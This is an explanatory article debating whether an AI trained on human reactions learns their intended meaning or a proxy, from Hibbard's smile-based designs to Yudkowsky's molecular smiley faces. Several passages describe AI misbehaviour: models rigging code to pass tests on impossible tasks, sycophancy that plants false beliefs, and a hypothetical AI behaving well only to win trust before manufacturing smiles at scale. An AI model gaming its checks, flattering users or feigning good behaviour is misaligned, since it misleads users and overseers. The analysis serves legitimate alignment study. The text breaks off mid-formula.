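# Would an AI trained on human reactions learn what they mean, or a proxy for it?

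## What it means to train an AI on human reactions

Developers can train an AI system on how people react to what it does. These reactions include smiles, frowns, changes in tone of voice, and clicks on a heart or thumbs-down. Some are deliberate ratings, while others are implicit feedback, which people give without intending to teach the system anything.

Designers who train an AI on human reactions want those reactions to mean something, usually that the output really served the person. A proxy correlates with this intended meaning in the training data but may not elsewhere. Researchers have argued over which of the two a system would learn since Bill Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed basing future machines' values on learned recognition of human happiness.

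### Reward and policy

In a simple case, a woman asks a chat assistant whether she can deduct the cost of a desk from her taxes. The assistant says she can and names the form. She reads the answer and smiles.

Supervised learning starts from examples that each pair an input with a label. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then score the model on held-out examples, which they did not use in training. Supervised learning on reactions produces a reaction model of one of two kinds. The first kind reads a reaction, taking video of the woman's face as input and giving an estimate such as "pleased" as output. The second kind predicts a reaction, using the question and the answer to estimate the probability that she will smile.

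Either output can serve as a reward, the number that training pushes the system to increase. The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to do or say. In a chat assistant the policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible answer some probability. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe the usual order of work: developers train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it, commonly with a second model of human preferences supplying the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the goal of that fine-tuning as

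$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the policy before fine-tuning. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The woman's reactions affect this formula only through $r$. If $r$ is high for answers that make her smile, training makes such answers more probable, regardless of why they make her smile.

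### Where the labels come from

"Training on labelled human reactions" can mean three arrangements, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

In tagging, annotators watch recordings of other people's reactions and mark them as happy or unhappy. The label records how a person's face looked to an annotator, who need not know what the person was reacting to. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, collected such tags from video of people watching a simulated taxi. Without seeing what the taxi had done, annotators marked when each of seven types of gesture (smiles, pouts, eye-rolls and so on) began and ended, and classed it as positive, negative or neutral. Hibbard's proposal most naturally calls for labels like these.

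The reaction can also be used directly as the label for the AI's output, so nobody has to interpret a face. The tax answer is labelled 1 if the user gives it a heart and 0 if not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way to predict hearts on replies from Meta's chatbot. They call the hearts "practical proxies" for satisfaction.

In known-outcome labelling, by contrast, the experimenters already know how well things went for the person and use this to label the reaction. Cui and colleagues used this method in their main experiment. Seventeen people watched the taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for each passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings. They knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not why. A neural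 network then learned to estimate, from a short window of facial and head movement, which of the three events had just happened. The network received no information about the taxi or the road, so the researchers could apply it to a different task.

Errors enter these arrangements in different places. A tagger can misread a face. Hearts don't need that interpretation, but a user may leave one for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. Known outcomes give much firmer labels, though someone has to arrange beforehand for the observer to care about a result that the experimenter can measure. Tying money to a game score makes that easy, but in the tax example nobody knows the answer's true value when the woman smiles.

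### What the smile could stand for

Suppose the designers reward the assistant whenever she smiles. Training could then teach the system to seek any of at least four things:

- the facial display, meaning the raised corners of the mouth;
- the pleasure she felt;
- her judgement that the answer was good;
- the answer's really having served her, because the deduction was legitimate and she keeps the money.

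The designers want the last of these. In ordinary training data, all four usually occur together. People who get a correct answer tend to see that it is useful, feel pleased and show it, while a visibly useless answer brings none of the four. A system seeking any one of them would therefore behave the same way on such data, even though in each neighbouring pair one can occur without the other.

People sometimes smile without being pleased. In an experiment by Mui, Goudbeek and colleagues (2016), described in *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, Dutch and Chinese eight-year-olds played a number-guessing game rigged so that every child both won and lost. Of 126 usable clips of the moment of the result, 92 showed a smile: 47 after a win and 45 after a loss. Playing alongside a friend mattered more than the result, and made the odds of a smile 2.44 times as high. The researchers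 did not measure what the children felt, so some of the losers may have been enjoying themselves. Pain is a clearer case. *Smiling in Pain* lists the muscle movement of the smile among the expressions incongruent with pain that researchers most often report in people who are hurting, both in clinics and in laboratories.

People can enjoy a message without judging it as an answer. Han and colleagues noticed that users often leave a heart to close a conversation warmly. If the conversation was about taxes, a heart on the friendly goodbye gives little information about whether the tax advice was good.

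Ratings from users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, show that people's approval can diverge from what benefits them. Sharma and colleagues examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a sample of more than 500,000 interactions. Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The share was well below the baseline when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that went against their own values, often with expressions of regret. People therefore seem to have marked down the harm they noticed and approved of conversations whose harm they missed. The data are observational and each rating covers a whole conversation, so they cannot show that the false belief was what pleased users. A woman who believes a wrong tax answer smiles as sincerely as one who believes a right one, and she learns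 of the mistake from the tax office long after the developers have recorded her reaction.

### Misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals

Training on her smile can fail in two ways that are easy to run together.

Reward misspecification means that the reward differs from what the designers want. If the assistant earns a point for every smile, and a confident wrong answer makes the woman smile, the wrong answer earns a point. An assistant that learns to give confident wrong answers has then learned the behavior that earns points.

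Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is faultless. Suppose the developers stop counting smiles and pay an accountant to check every answer, so that the assistant earns a point only for answers that serve the user. If the correct answers in training are also the ones users smile at, the policy may learn to aim at smiles, because doing so earns just as many points. The fault appears only under distribution shift, when the cases the assistant meets later differ from those in training. For example, it would tell users that their holiday is tax-deductible when it isn't, because they would like to hear it.

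Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in a video game called CoinRun. Their agent earned a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still handling the obstacles competently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system remains competent in this way. A system that gets stuck under new conditions has also failed, but it has not pursued a wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can also specify the goal imperfectly and the system can then generalise badly from what they did specify.

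When a reward is learned, it is harder to separate a wrong reward from bad generalisation. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of robot runs. In one task a robot arm had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and in most of the training runs the spoon approached from the front. The reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. A spoon that went past the mouth therefore scored higher than one that stopped there, and the policy trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The comparisons were sound, so the reward model generalised badly from good labels, but the policy was trained on a wrong reward from the start. Tien and colleagues distinguish their case from goal misgeneralisation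 for this reason, because in goal misgeneralisation the true reward is present throughout training.

Training an assistant on smiles through a reaction model can go wrong in three ways. Smiles may be the wrong thing to reward, the reaction model may learn the wrong pattern from them, and the policy may learn the wrong goal from the reaction model.

### The limits of held-out tests

Researchers usually check a trained model by scoring it on held-out examples. If a reaction model matches 98 percent of the held-out labels, that is good evidence that it has not simply memorised its training set. But the score can't show which of the four targets the model follows if all four coincide in the held-out examples too. A detector of raised mouth corners and a perfect judge of human benefit would then give the same output on every example and get the same score. Drawing more examples from the same source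 would not help to distinguish them.

Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of a model's parameters can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on later data. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one pattern rather than another that also fits the training data.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a case where the gap between what the labels mean and a proxy for it is easy to measure. A simulated robot faces two cubes that differ in size and colour, and the labels always favour handling the larger one. In the pulling task, the larger cube was red throughout training. A reward model working from images ranked held-out pairs with an accuracy of 1.000, which fell to 0.053 after the researchers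 swapped the colours. Guessing would have scored about 0.5, so the model was following colour. A second reward model, which received the state of the simulation instead of images, fell only to 0.867 after the swap, although its held-out accuracy was also 1.000.

That experiment was designed so that two features always coincided, which seldom happens in real data. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of how helpful an answer was, the largest models averaged 69.2 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with 69 percent accuracy can disagree often, and the result doesn't show which target any of them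 had learned. But it does show that models with nearly identical scores can differ in ways that matter once a policy is optimised against them. The spoon-feeding reward model is a clearer example. It scored 97.6 percent on held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for a policy trained on the true reward.

To distinguish what human reactions mean from a proxy for it, developers need cases where the two differ, labelled by someone who knows which one matters. People disagree about how well a capable system could learn the difference without such cases.

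### The three positions

Hibbard (2006) holds that by the time anyone can build a superintelligent machine, it will recognise human expressions more accurately than any person can, so it would learn the intended meaning and not mistake a picture of a smile for a happy human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in the essay *Magical Categories* that any set of labels fits a vast number of concepts, so the system could easily learn a proxy and would still seem to work as long as pleasing people was its only way to get smiles. A third position is that the system should treat a smile as evidence of what the person wants and never as the thing to maximise. This position can build on the work of Cui and colleagues, who model a reaction as an observation shaped by the person's hidden reward function.

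## The case that a capable AI would learn the intended meaning

People learn what a smile means from examples, and hardly anyone confuses a drawing of a smile with a happy person. Those who expect a capable AI to learn the intended meaning see no reason for a machine with more examples and more intelligence to do worse. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, based an AI design on that expectation.

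### Hibbard's two designs

Hibbard turned to human reactions because he distrusted rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm people, but laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. Hibbard worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" and preferred to give machines values that would guide everything they learned to do.

In Hibbard's 2001 plan, engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They then "hard-wire" the result into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces what the machine has been doing and unhappiness discourages it. In the tax example, nobody would change the reaction model once it began to supply the reward. Machines could also learn to predict future happiness, or measures such as health and wealth,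 and treat the predictions as values. Hibbard warned against reducing these values to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He compared the approach he wanted to that of a mother, who "values each child and focuses her energy where it is needed".

Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard (2004) dropped the hard-wiring. He pointed out that a fixed recogniser would go out of date in a changing world, especially one that intelligent machines were changing. He proposed two kinds of learning process side by side. One keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. The other learns behaviour, and is reinforced by happiness as the recogniser currently defines it. If the assistant took the woman's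 polite smile for delight, people could disagree, and the corrected reading would change the rewards for later tax answers.

The 2004 design also puts heavy weight on long-term happiness, to prevent behaviour that pleases people now and makes them miserable later. Hibbard gives no formula, but in the usual notation of reinforcement learning (learning from reward which behaviour pays off) the system would maximise

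$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}h_t\Big]$$

where $h_t$ is the happiness it recognises on day $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the future loses weight. Suppose the tax office writes to the woman 300 days after a wrong answer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, her dismay has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so the wrong answer costs the assistant practically nothing. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the weight is 0.74, and the letter counts almost three-quarters as much as today's smile. Hibbard expected heavy long-term weighting to make machines study the conditions that keep people happy over time, which they could not do by looking at faces alone.

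The design is circular because the people whose agreement corrects the recogniser are those it already classifies as human. An early mistake about who is human could therefore persist. In 2006 Hibbard still defended using recognised happiness as the reward, but he later moved away from it.

### The contradiction in the smiley-face scenario

Yudkowsky had asked whether a superintelligence wired to a smile detector would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that the scenario rests on contradictory assumptions. With the help of his emails from the same month, the argument can be set out in steps:

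1. The machine in the scenario can remake the galaxy, so it is far more intelligent than any person.
2. Telling a tiny drawn smile from a human face is easy. Even the simple neural networks of 2006 could learn to do it.
3. Recognising people and their emotions is part of intelligence, so a machine that far surpasses people elsewhere will not fall below them here.
4. The machine's reward depends on that recognition.
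5. The machine therefore gains nothing by making pictures of smiles.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Yudkowsky objected that a machine can notice that two things differ and still put them in the same category. Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, accepted the distinction and agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own phrase about recognising emotions accurately. But he thought the 2004 design already dealt with the problem. He argued that people disagree about borderline cases but agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, and that they rely on such agreement to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent learner, in his view, would come to share those classifications if agreement with people reinforced its learning.

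This makes step 3 much more plausible, because it no longer includes the claim that every intelligent machine will sort the world as people do. It also limits the argument to designs in which the reinforcement for agreement continues, which excludes the hard-wired recogniser of 2001. Hibbard repudiated that design in the same email, and he had already asked Yudkowsky to criticise the newer version in an email of 5 June.

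Hibbard's second argument was a dilemma. He believed that human brains work by reinforcement learning, with algorithms nobody had yet worked out. He argued that if reinforcement learning is not enough for intelligence, a machine built on it is no threat, and if it is enough, the machine can learn human classifications, since brains do. The dilemma leaves out a machine with uneven abilities, one good enough at planning to be dangerous before it is good at judging what makes a life go well.

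### Loosemore on rigid goals

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side and examined the kind of machine that disaster stories assume. In the title's story, a machine told to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. According to Loosemore, such a machine stores its goal as an explicit statement, uses a planner to break that goal into smaller ones, and treats the planner's conclusions as certain whatever the context. He calls the last assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

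He thinks no superintelligence could hold to it. Such a machine would know that abstract words have fuzzy boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors and that it had to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the drip conflicts with what they intended, and that design errors are known to cause this sort of conclusion, their protest would be evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. If the machine answered "I don't care", it would be acting as though it were infallible while knowing that it wasn't.

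Loosemore proposes instead a system that reasons by satisfying a very large number of weak constraints at once, none of which settles the matter alone. People read a smudged word in a similar way, using the visible letters, the rest of the sentence and the subject of the page. The system's goals would work the same way as its thoughts. "Make people happy" would be one constraint among thousands, and the machine would put people on a dopamine drip only if that plan held up against everything else it had learned about them, including the fact that they were fighting it. Loosemore adds that about seven billion humans already had minds of this sort, while nobody had built a general intelligence that reasons by rigid logic.

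Today's AI resembles the architecture he proposed. He compared his alternative to neural networks, and today's language models are neural networks with no written goal statement that a programmer could look up. His argument from contradiction is weaker. The machine can learn from the protest what its makers wanted, but that is evidence of a mistake only if the machine is trying to do what they wanted. A machine that aims at smiles could believe what its programmers say about their intentions and still find no error in its plan. Weak constraints don't guarantee the right aim either. The CoinRun agent was also a neural network, and it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

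### Learned faces and legible judgements

When Hibbard wrote in 2001, nobody could point to a machine that had learned a subtle human concept from examples. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has changed this. He builds on a comparison by the researcher Katja Grace. A human face is also too complicated for anyone to write down its rules, but image generators trained on photographs make convincing faces with no vital feature missing. If networks can learn faces this well, they may also be able to learn what happiness looks like across faces, voices and situations.

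One reply is that these generators never face the hard test. If someone searches for the image that a face classifier scores highest, the result is a nightmare and not a face. Cannell accepts this, and says it shows only that the search is a bad way to use a classifier. A classifier learns where the boundary lies between faces and everything else, and it contains little information about what real faces are like. Modern generators add that information. In symbols, they draw from

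$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a possible picture, $p(x)$ is how likely such a picture is among real ones, and $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is the classifier's verdict. Maximising the verdict alone leads to freakish images for which $p(x)$ is close to zero. Cannell suggests that an AI could plan in the same way, with $x$ as a possible future. A galaxy full of drawn smiles would then have such a low $p(x)$ that the planner would hardly ever choose it, even if the recogniser scored it highly by mistake. The KL term in the fine-tuning formula has a similar effect on a chat assistant.

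Critics replied to Cannell that a planner kept close to the familiar also misses good outcomes that look nothing like the past, and that people will want powerful AI for exactly those outcomes. Keeping the planner close to the familiar helps most with requests like the tax question, where good answers are common and the assistant doesn't need to invent a strange one.

Cannell also separates two meanings of "learning human values". An advanced AI will probably learn what people value as part of its picture of the world, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to act on those values. Hibbard's 2001 plan was instead to train a recogniser early and make its output the reward. That plan depends on whether the recogniser can be good enough before the AI becomes powerful. Cannell isn't optimistic about the plan as written, but he thinks deep learning has made an adequate early recogniser much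 more likely than it seemed in 2001.

Matthew Barnett made a related argument in 2023 about GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. It concerned what Yudkowsky and his colleagues called value identification, which means producing a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked which outcomes were good, about as reliably as an average person, and it usually did what people meant when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett concluded that value identification had turned out easier than the pessimists' earlier writing implied. People often mistake his argument for the claim that AI understands human values, which he noted Yudkowsky and his colleagues had always expected of a superintelligence. A system might understand values perfectly and still be useless for value identification, because it could lie or say nothing. Barnett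 did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it called good.

A recogniser of this kind could do more than Hibbard's simple machines, whose only input was the person. A language model can use the woman's question, the answer and her smile together to judge that the answer was wrong and the smile misplaced. Barnett considers the judgement of an average person a reasonable standard. It is for many tasks, but a recogniser with only average judgement could still miss the wrong answer, as the woman did.

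### How children learn from reactions

A toddler reaches for a hot pan, sees her father's alarmed face and stops. After many such moments, she has an idea of danger that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. This is how children learn part of what their actions mean to others, and people who think a capable AI would learn the intended meaning take it as proof that reactions can teach more than how to get reactions.

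In an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) argued that any truly intelligent AI would come to connect human happiness with family, friends, food, freedom and meaningful work, and would count drug addiction as a form of unhappiness. He compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which starts with simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the baby learns how its mother and its surroundings work, it connects these simple values to a rich set of values about her. Hibbard also gave himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but nothing he knows about the world makes him want to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

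A later version of the comparison rests on how training works. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare training an AI to evolution and conclude that the AI's final aims are almost impossible to predict. The paper argues that "you do get what you train for". Evolution works on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly, much as learning changes the connections in a brain. On this account, a trained network is more like a person brought up in a culture than like an evolved species, and someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

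Children don't start from nothing, however. Hibbard's 2004 paper itself cites the computer scientist Eric Baum for the point that evolution gave brains biases about the world that make their learning efficient. People also have a strong need to belong, which gives other people's approval a hold over them. A machine without these inclinations might learn from the father's alarm only to leave the pan alone while he is watching. (Some children learn that as well.)

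The slogan about training also applies to a misspecified reward, which gives developers exactly what they trained for. Barnett and colleagues themselves list sycophancy and reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. Sycophancy is flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and reward hacking is raising the reward in ways that defeat its purpose. Their comparison with upbringing gives some reason to trust that training will produce the policy the reward favors, but not that developers will choose the right reward.

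### The view in 2025 and 2026

The most recent defenders answer the point about inborn biases by arguing that a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned concepts such as honesty, kindness and harm before anyone gives it a thumbs-up. Training on human reactions then only has to select the concept of a helpful answer from those the model already has. Many proxies would still fit the same thumbs-up, but the intended meaning would have a head start that it lacked in the smile detector of 2001.

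Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default*, argues that models learn good and bad from this first stage of training, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. He points to a small experiment by Cundy and a colleague that resembles Hibbard's hard-wired design. They trained a detector to read signs of lying from a model's internal activity, then trained a model on a reward based on that detector. Lies fell from 25 percent to 5 percent, even though the experimenters never updated the detector during training. This is evidence that a policy can improve against a fixed recogniser without learning to fool it. However, the detector had access to the model's internal activity, whereas the woman's smile can reflect only what she noticed.

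David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, goes further. In *Dialogue* (2026), an exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he suggests that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. He thinks the most efficient way for a system to become generally capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, which it then makes more coherent. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. The change shows how strongly the models' behaviour impressed him, but it is not separate evidence about what an AI learns from human reactions.

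### From recognising a concept to pursuing it

All these arguments support the claim that a capable AI would recognise what people mean more strongly than the claim that it would act on it. Hibbard's design connects the two by using the recogniser's output as the reward, and Cannell believes that once a network has learned a clear concept, getting an AI to optimise for it is straightforward. But a policy trained on a correct reward can still learn to pursue a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

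Some of Garriga-Alonso's own evidence shows that a model can apply the right concept as a judge while acting against it. He reports that when models cheat on a task to raise their reward, they will say, if asked, that they are cheating and that it is wrong. He finds this encouraging, since developers can use a model's judgement to catch its cheating, and he sees less cheating with each release. A commenter on *Alignment will happen by default* cited Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Given impossible programming tasks, the model cheated 35 percent of the time, even when told to report unreasonable tasks and not to rig its code to the tests.

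Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. People can still check most of what today's models do, but Hibbard's argument was about machines whose work nobody could check.

For the tax assistant, the missing evidence would come from asking one model the same question twice. Developers would first train it on smiles, using data in which people smiled more when told their holiday was deductible than when told the truth. They would then ask it, as a judge, whether a particular holiday is deductible. Then a user who badly wants to deduct that holiday would ask. If the model correctly answered no both times, the concept it can recognise would also be guiding what it does.

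## The case that it would learn a proxy

Yudkowsky thinks Hibbard's plan fails in two places. A machine could learn the wrong category from its examples of happy people. Even if it learned the right category of smile, a powerful machine would do terrible things to get more smiles. Progress in AI has done a lot to answer the objection about categories, but much less to answer the one about power.

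### What the labels leave open

Yudkowsky agreed that any superintelligence could tell a drawn smile from a human face, since two different pictures are different strings of ones and zeros. But in an email to Hibbard on 12 June 2006, he pointed out that no picture comes with a tag that marks it as a good example. Two years later Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, developed the point into a longer argument:

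1. A label tells the learner how to sort one case. It doesn't settle any other case.
2. Many concepts fit any given set of labels. They agree on the labelled cases and disagree elsewhere.
3. The learner's inductive bias determines which of these concepts it learns. Extra computing power doesn't help if that bias differs from the designers' own.
4. The designers' concept depends partly on values that made no difference to the labels they gave, so a learner can't recover those values from the labels.

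The last and least obvious step is that what people count as a smile depends on their purpose. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting artworks would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard wouldn't count paint as a smile, because his knowledge of what he wants his AI to do shapes his judgement without his noticing.

A harder example is the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Yudkowsky imagines showing an AI pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. No number of these pictures would teach it whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to think about the issues her case raised.

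This argument works well against a learner that knows only its labelled examples, as Hibbard's simple machines of 2001 would, but less well against a language model, which has read what people wrote about Schiavo. The two examples also differ in how much people agree about them. People disagreed bitterly about Schiavo, but hardly anyone thinks a drawing is happy, and Hibbard was relying on that sort of near-unanimous agreement.

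### A count with three features

Yudkowsky took the second step from his earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, which argues that possible concepts vastly outnumber possible things. The reference entry *superexponential conceptspace* on LessWrong, the forum where he published much of this work, gives the formula. With $n$ yes-or-no features, there are $2^n$ kinds of object. A concept can include or leave out each kind, so there are $2^{2^n}$ concepts.

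For example, three features give 8 kinds of object and 256 concepts. Suppose the designers label only two kinds, a person smiling with pleasure and a displeased person who isn't smiling.

| Curved mouth | Living human | Pleased | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | a woman smiling at good news | smile |
| yes | yes | no | a polite smile | none |
| yes | no | yes | a contented dolphin | none |
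| yes | no | no | a drawn smile | none |
| no | yes | yes | a woman quietly pleased | none |
| no | yes | no | a frowning man | not a smile |
| no | no | yes | a contented cat | none |
| no | no | no | a boat | none |

The two labels leave $2^6 = 64$ concepts, and 32 of those count the drawn smile as a smile. If the designers also label the cat and the boat, 16 concepts remain and 8 of them count it. The share stays at one half until they label the drawing itself.

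Taken alone, this count proves very little, since it would also show that nobody can learn anything from examples. Half of the remaining concepts include any given unlabelled kind, so a learner that gave all 64 equal weight would have to guess about anything new. Real learners generalise because they don't weigh all concepts equally. Yudkowsky accepts this, calling supervised learning "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

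A bias can help or hurt. Suppose a learner considers only the seven rules that require one or more of the three features. Six of them fit the two original labels, and only one of those six, "has a curved mouth", counts the drawn smile as a smile. One in six is better than one half. Now suppose the learner also prefers the shortest rule that fits, which leaves "has a curved mouth" and "is pleased". The designers then correctly label the contented cat "not a smile", which eliminates "is pleased". Only "has a curved mouth" is left, so the extra correct label guarantees that this learner will count drawings as smiles.

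Real images have far more features. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, which allows $2^{65536}$ pictures and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of sorting them into two groups. But the larger number doesn't strengthen the argument, because what the learner learns still depends on which concepts it prefers.

### The molecular smiley face

In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI learns from three human smiles labeled positive and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car labeled negative. It then grows into a superintelligence and meets eleven new things: a human smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (imagined machines that build things atom by atom) and two molecule-sized smiley faces. It could count only the human smile as positive, or the human smile and both molecular faces. Either choice fits all the training examples, and so do the other 2,046 ways of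 labeling the eleven things as positive or negative.

In the 2006 version, which he sent to Hibbard, the negative examples were dogs, cats, boats and a car. Because none of them were frowns, a machine that had only learned to detect human faces would also have fitted the labels. The frowns he added in 2008 exclude that proxy. Designers can keep excluding proxies they think of, but Yudkowsky worries about cases that don't occur to them. In an earlier email to Hibbard, on 6 June 2006, he argued that while the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them. Once it can make them, the programmers' frowns are too few to outweigh a vast number of tiny smiles.

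Designers can draw and label a molecular smiley face without waiting for one to exist, and this example is so famous that they are unlikely to forget it. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore asks what else people would leave out because it seemed too obvious to mention. He would like a learner that notices when its examples don't settle something and asks about it, but he sees a practical difficulty. The system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about elevation, and the programmers might lose interest long before it asks whether happy people need brains.

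Soares also suggests that a system with a good enough understanding of human beings could work out for itself that people care more about brains than about breezes. Language models now have much of that knowledge, which makes such an absurd mistake less likely. Soares saw the remaining difficulty as getting the system to use what it knows in the right way.

### The tank story

Yudkowsky and Soares both illustrate the danger with a story about the US Army. In Yudkowsky's telling, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half the pictures, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found the network did no better than chance. The researchers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

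The tank story probably isn't true. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found an original source and that it might not be true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ in the decade, the country, the kind of tank and the cue that distinguished the pictures. One person remembered hearing it in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. The earliest full version in print is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, who called it a legend. In their version, the tanks were photographed in sunny weather. Soares cites them for the story but says the tanks were photographed in cloudy weather.

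The tank story likely began with a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky about a talk he had attended in Los Angeles some fifty years earlier, where the speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall of Philco-Ford did real research on detecting tanks in images at the time. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and neither researcher reported a failure of this kind.

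Modern image networks would be unlikely to make this mistake, because their design favours edges and shapes over overall brightness, and developers often vary the brightness of training pictures. This fits Yudkowsky's third step, since a different bias leads to a different concept. The legend isn't needed as evidence, because the reward model that followed a cube's colour instead of its size made the same kind of mistake in a documented experiment.

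Yudkowsky gave Hibbard a reversed version of the tank story, which shows better than the original that the network's answer is a mistake only in relation to what the researchers wanted. Suppose they had wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs and labels, and found that the network had learned to detect tanks. They would have thought it just as stupid as the network that learned to detect the weather.

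### Manufactured smiles

Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the AI's concept of a smile covers exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it has advanced technology of its own, it can fix people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies of those faces.

He had already used a form of this argument in 2003, when he told Hibbard that an AI rewarded for expressions of happiness would end up building quintillions of tiny mannequins. The AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the means to replace people, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. Hibbard complained that the same argument would defeat any value defined in terms of something observable. It does apply to nearly all such values, but that doesn't make it wrong. A system with enough power over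 the world can usually produce an observable sign without what the sign stood for. The tax assistant, for example, could play the camera a recording of the woman smiling.

A commenter on *Magical Categories* thought that Yudkowsky understated the problem. An AI that counted smiles and planned far ahead would care very little about the few it could get from its programmers. It would behave well early on mainly to gain their trust, so that it could make far more smiles later. The programmers could then learn almost nothing from its early good behaviour. But this argument requires a system that already plans over long periods and understands its own situation, and Yudkowsky's simpler version does not.

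Soares gives a more general explanation of why the result would be so strange. Hibbard's system would mostly build cheap animatronic figures, he argues, and he pictures the possible outcomes along three axes. One is the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, another is their average size, and the last is their average moral worth. In everyone's experience so far, nearly all such objects have been people, about two metres tall and with full moral worth. The goal mentions only the number. If the system has a fixed mass $M$ of material and each figure has mass $m$, it can make

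$$N = \frac{M}{m}$$

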